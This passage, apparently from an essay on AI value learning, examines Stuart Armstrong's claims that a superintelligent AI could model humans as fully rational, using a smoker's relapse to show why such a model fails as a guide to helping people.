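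Armstrong also denies that there is a further fact, but he draws a less reassuring conclusion. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he writes that the simplest account of people's preferences, on which they are always fully rational, is "known to be wrong". Yet in his post on stances, he says that a superintelligent AI could know everything about human behaviour, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. These claims are compatible if he means that the account is wrong as a guide to helping people but not as a description of what they do. If the AI acted on its conclusion, it would treat a man's relapse into smoking as exactly what he wanted. An interpretationist could answer that the AI has misunderstood the word "want", but correcting this misunderstanding would help the man only if the AI also began to care about wants in our sense.
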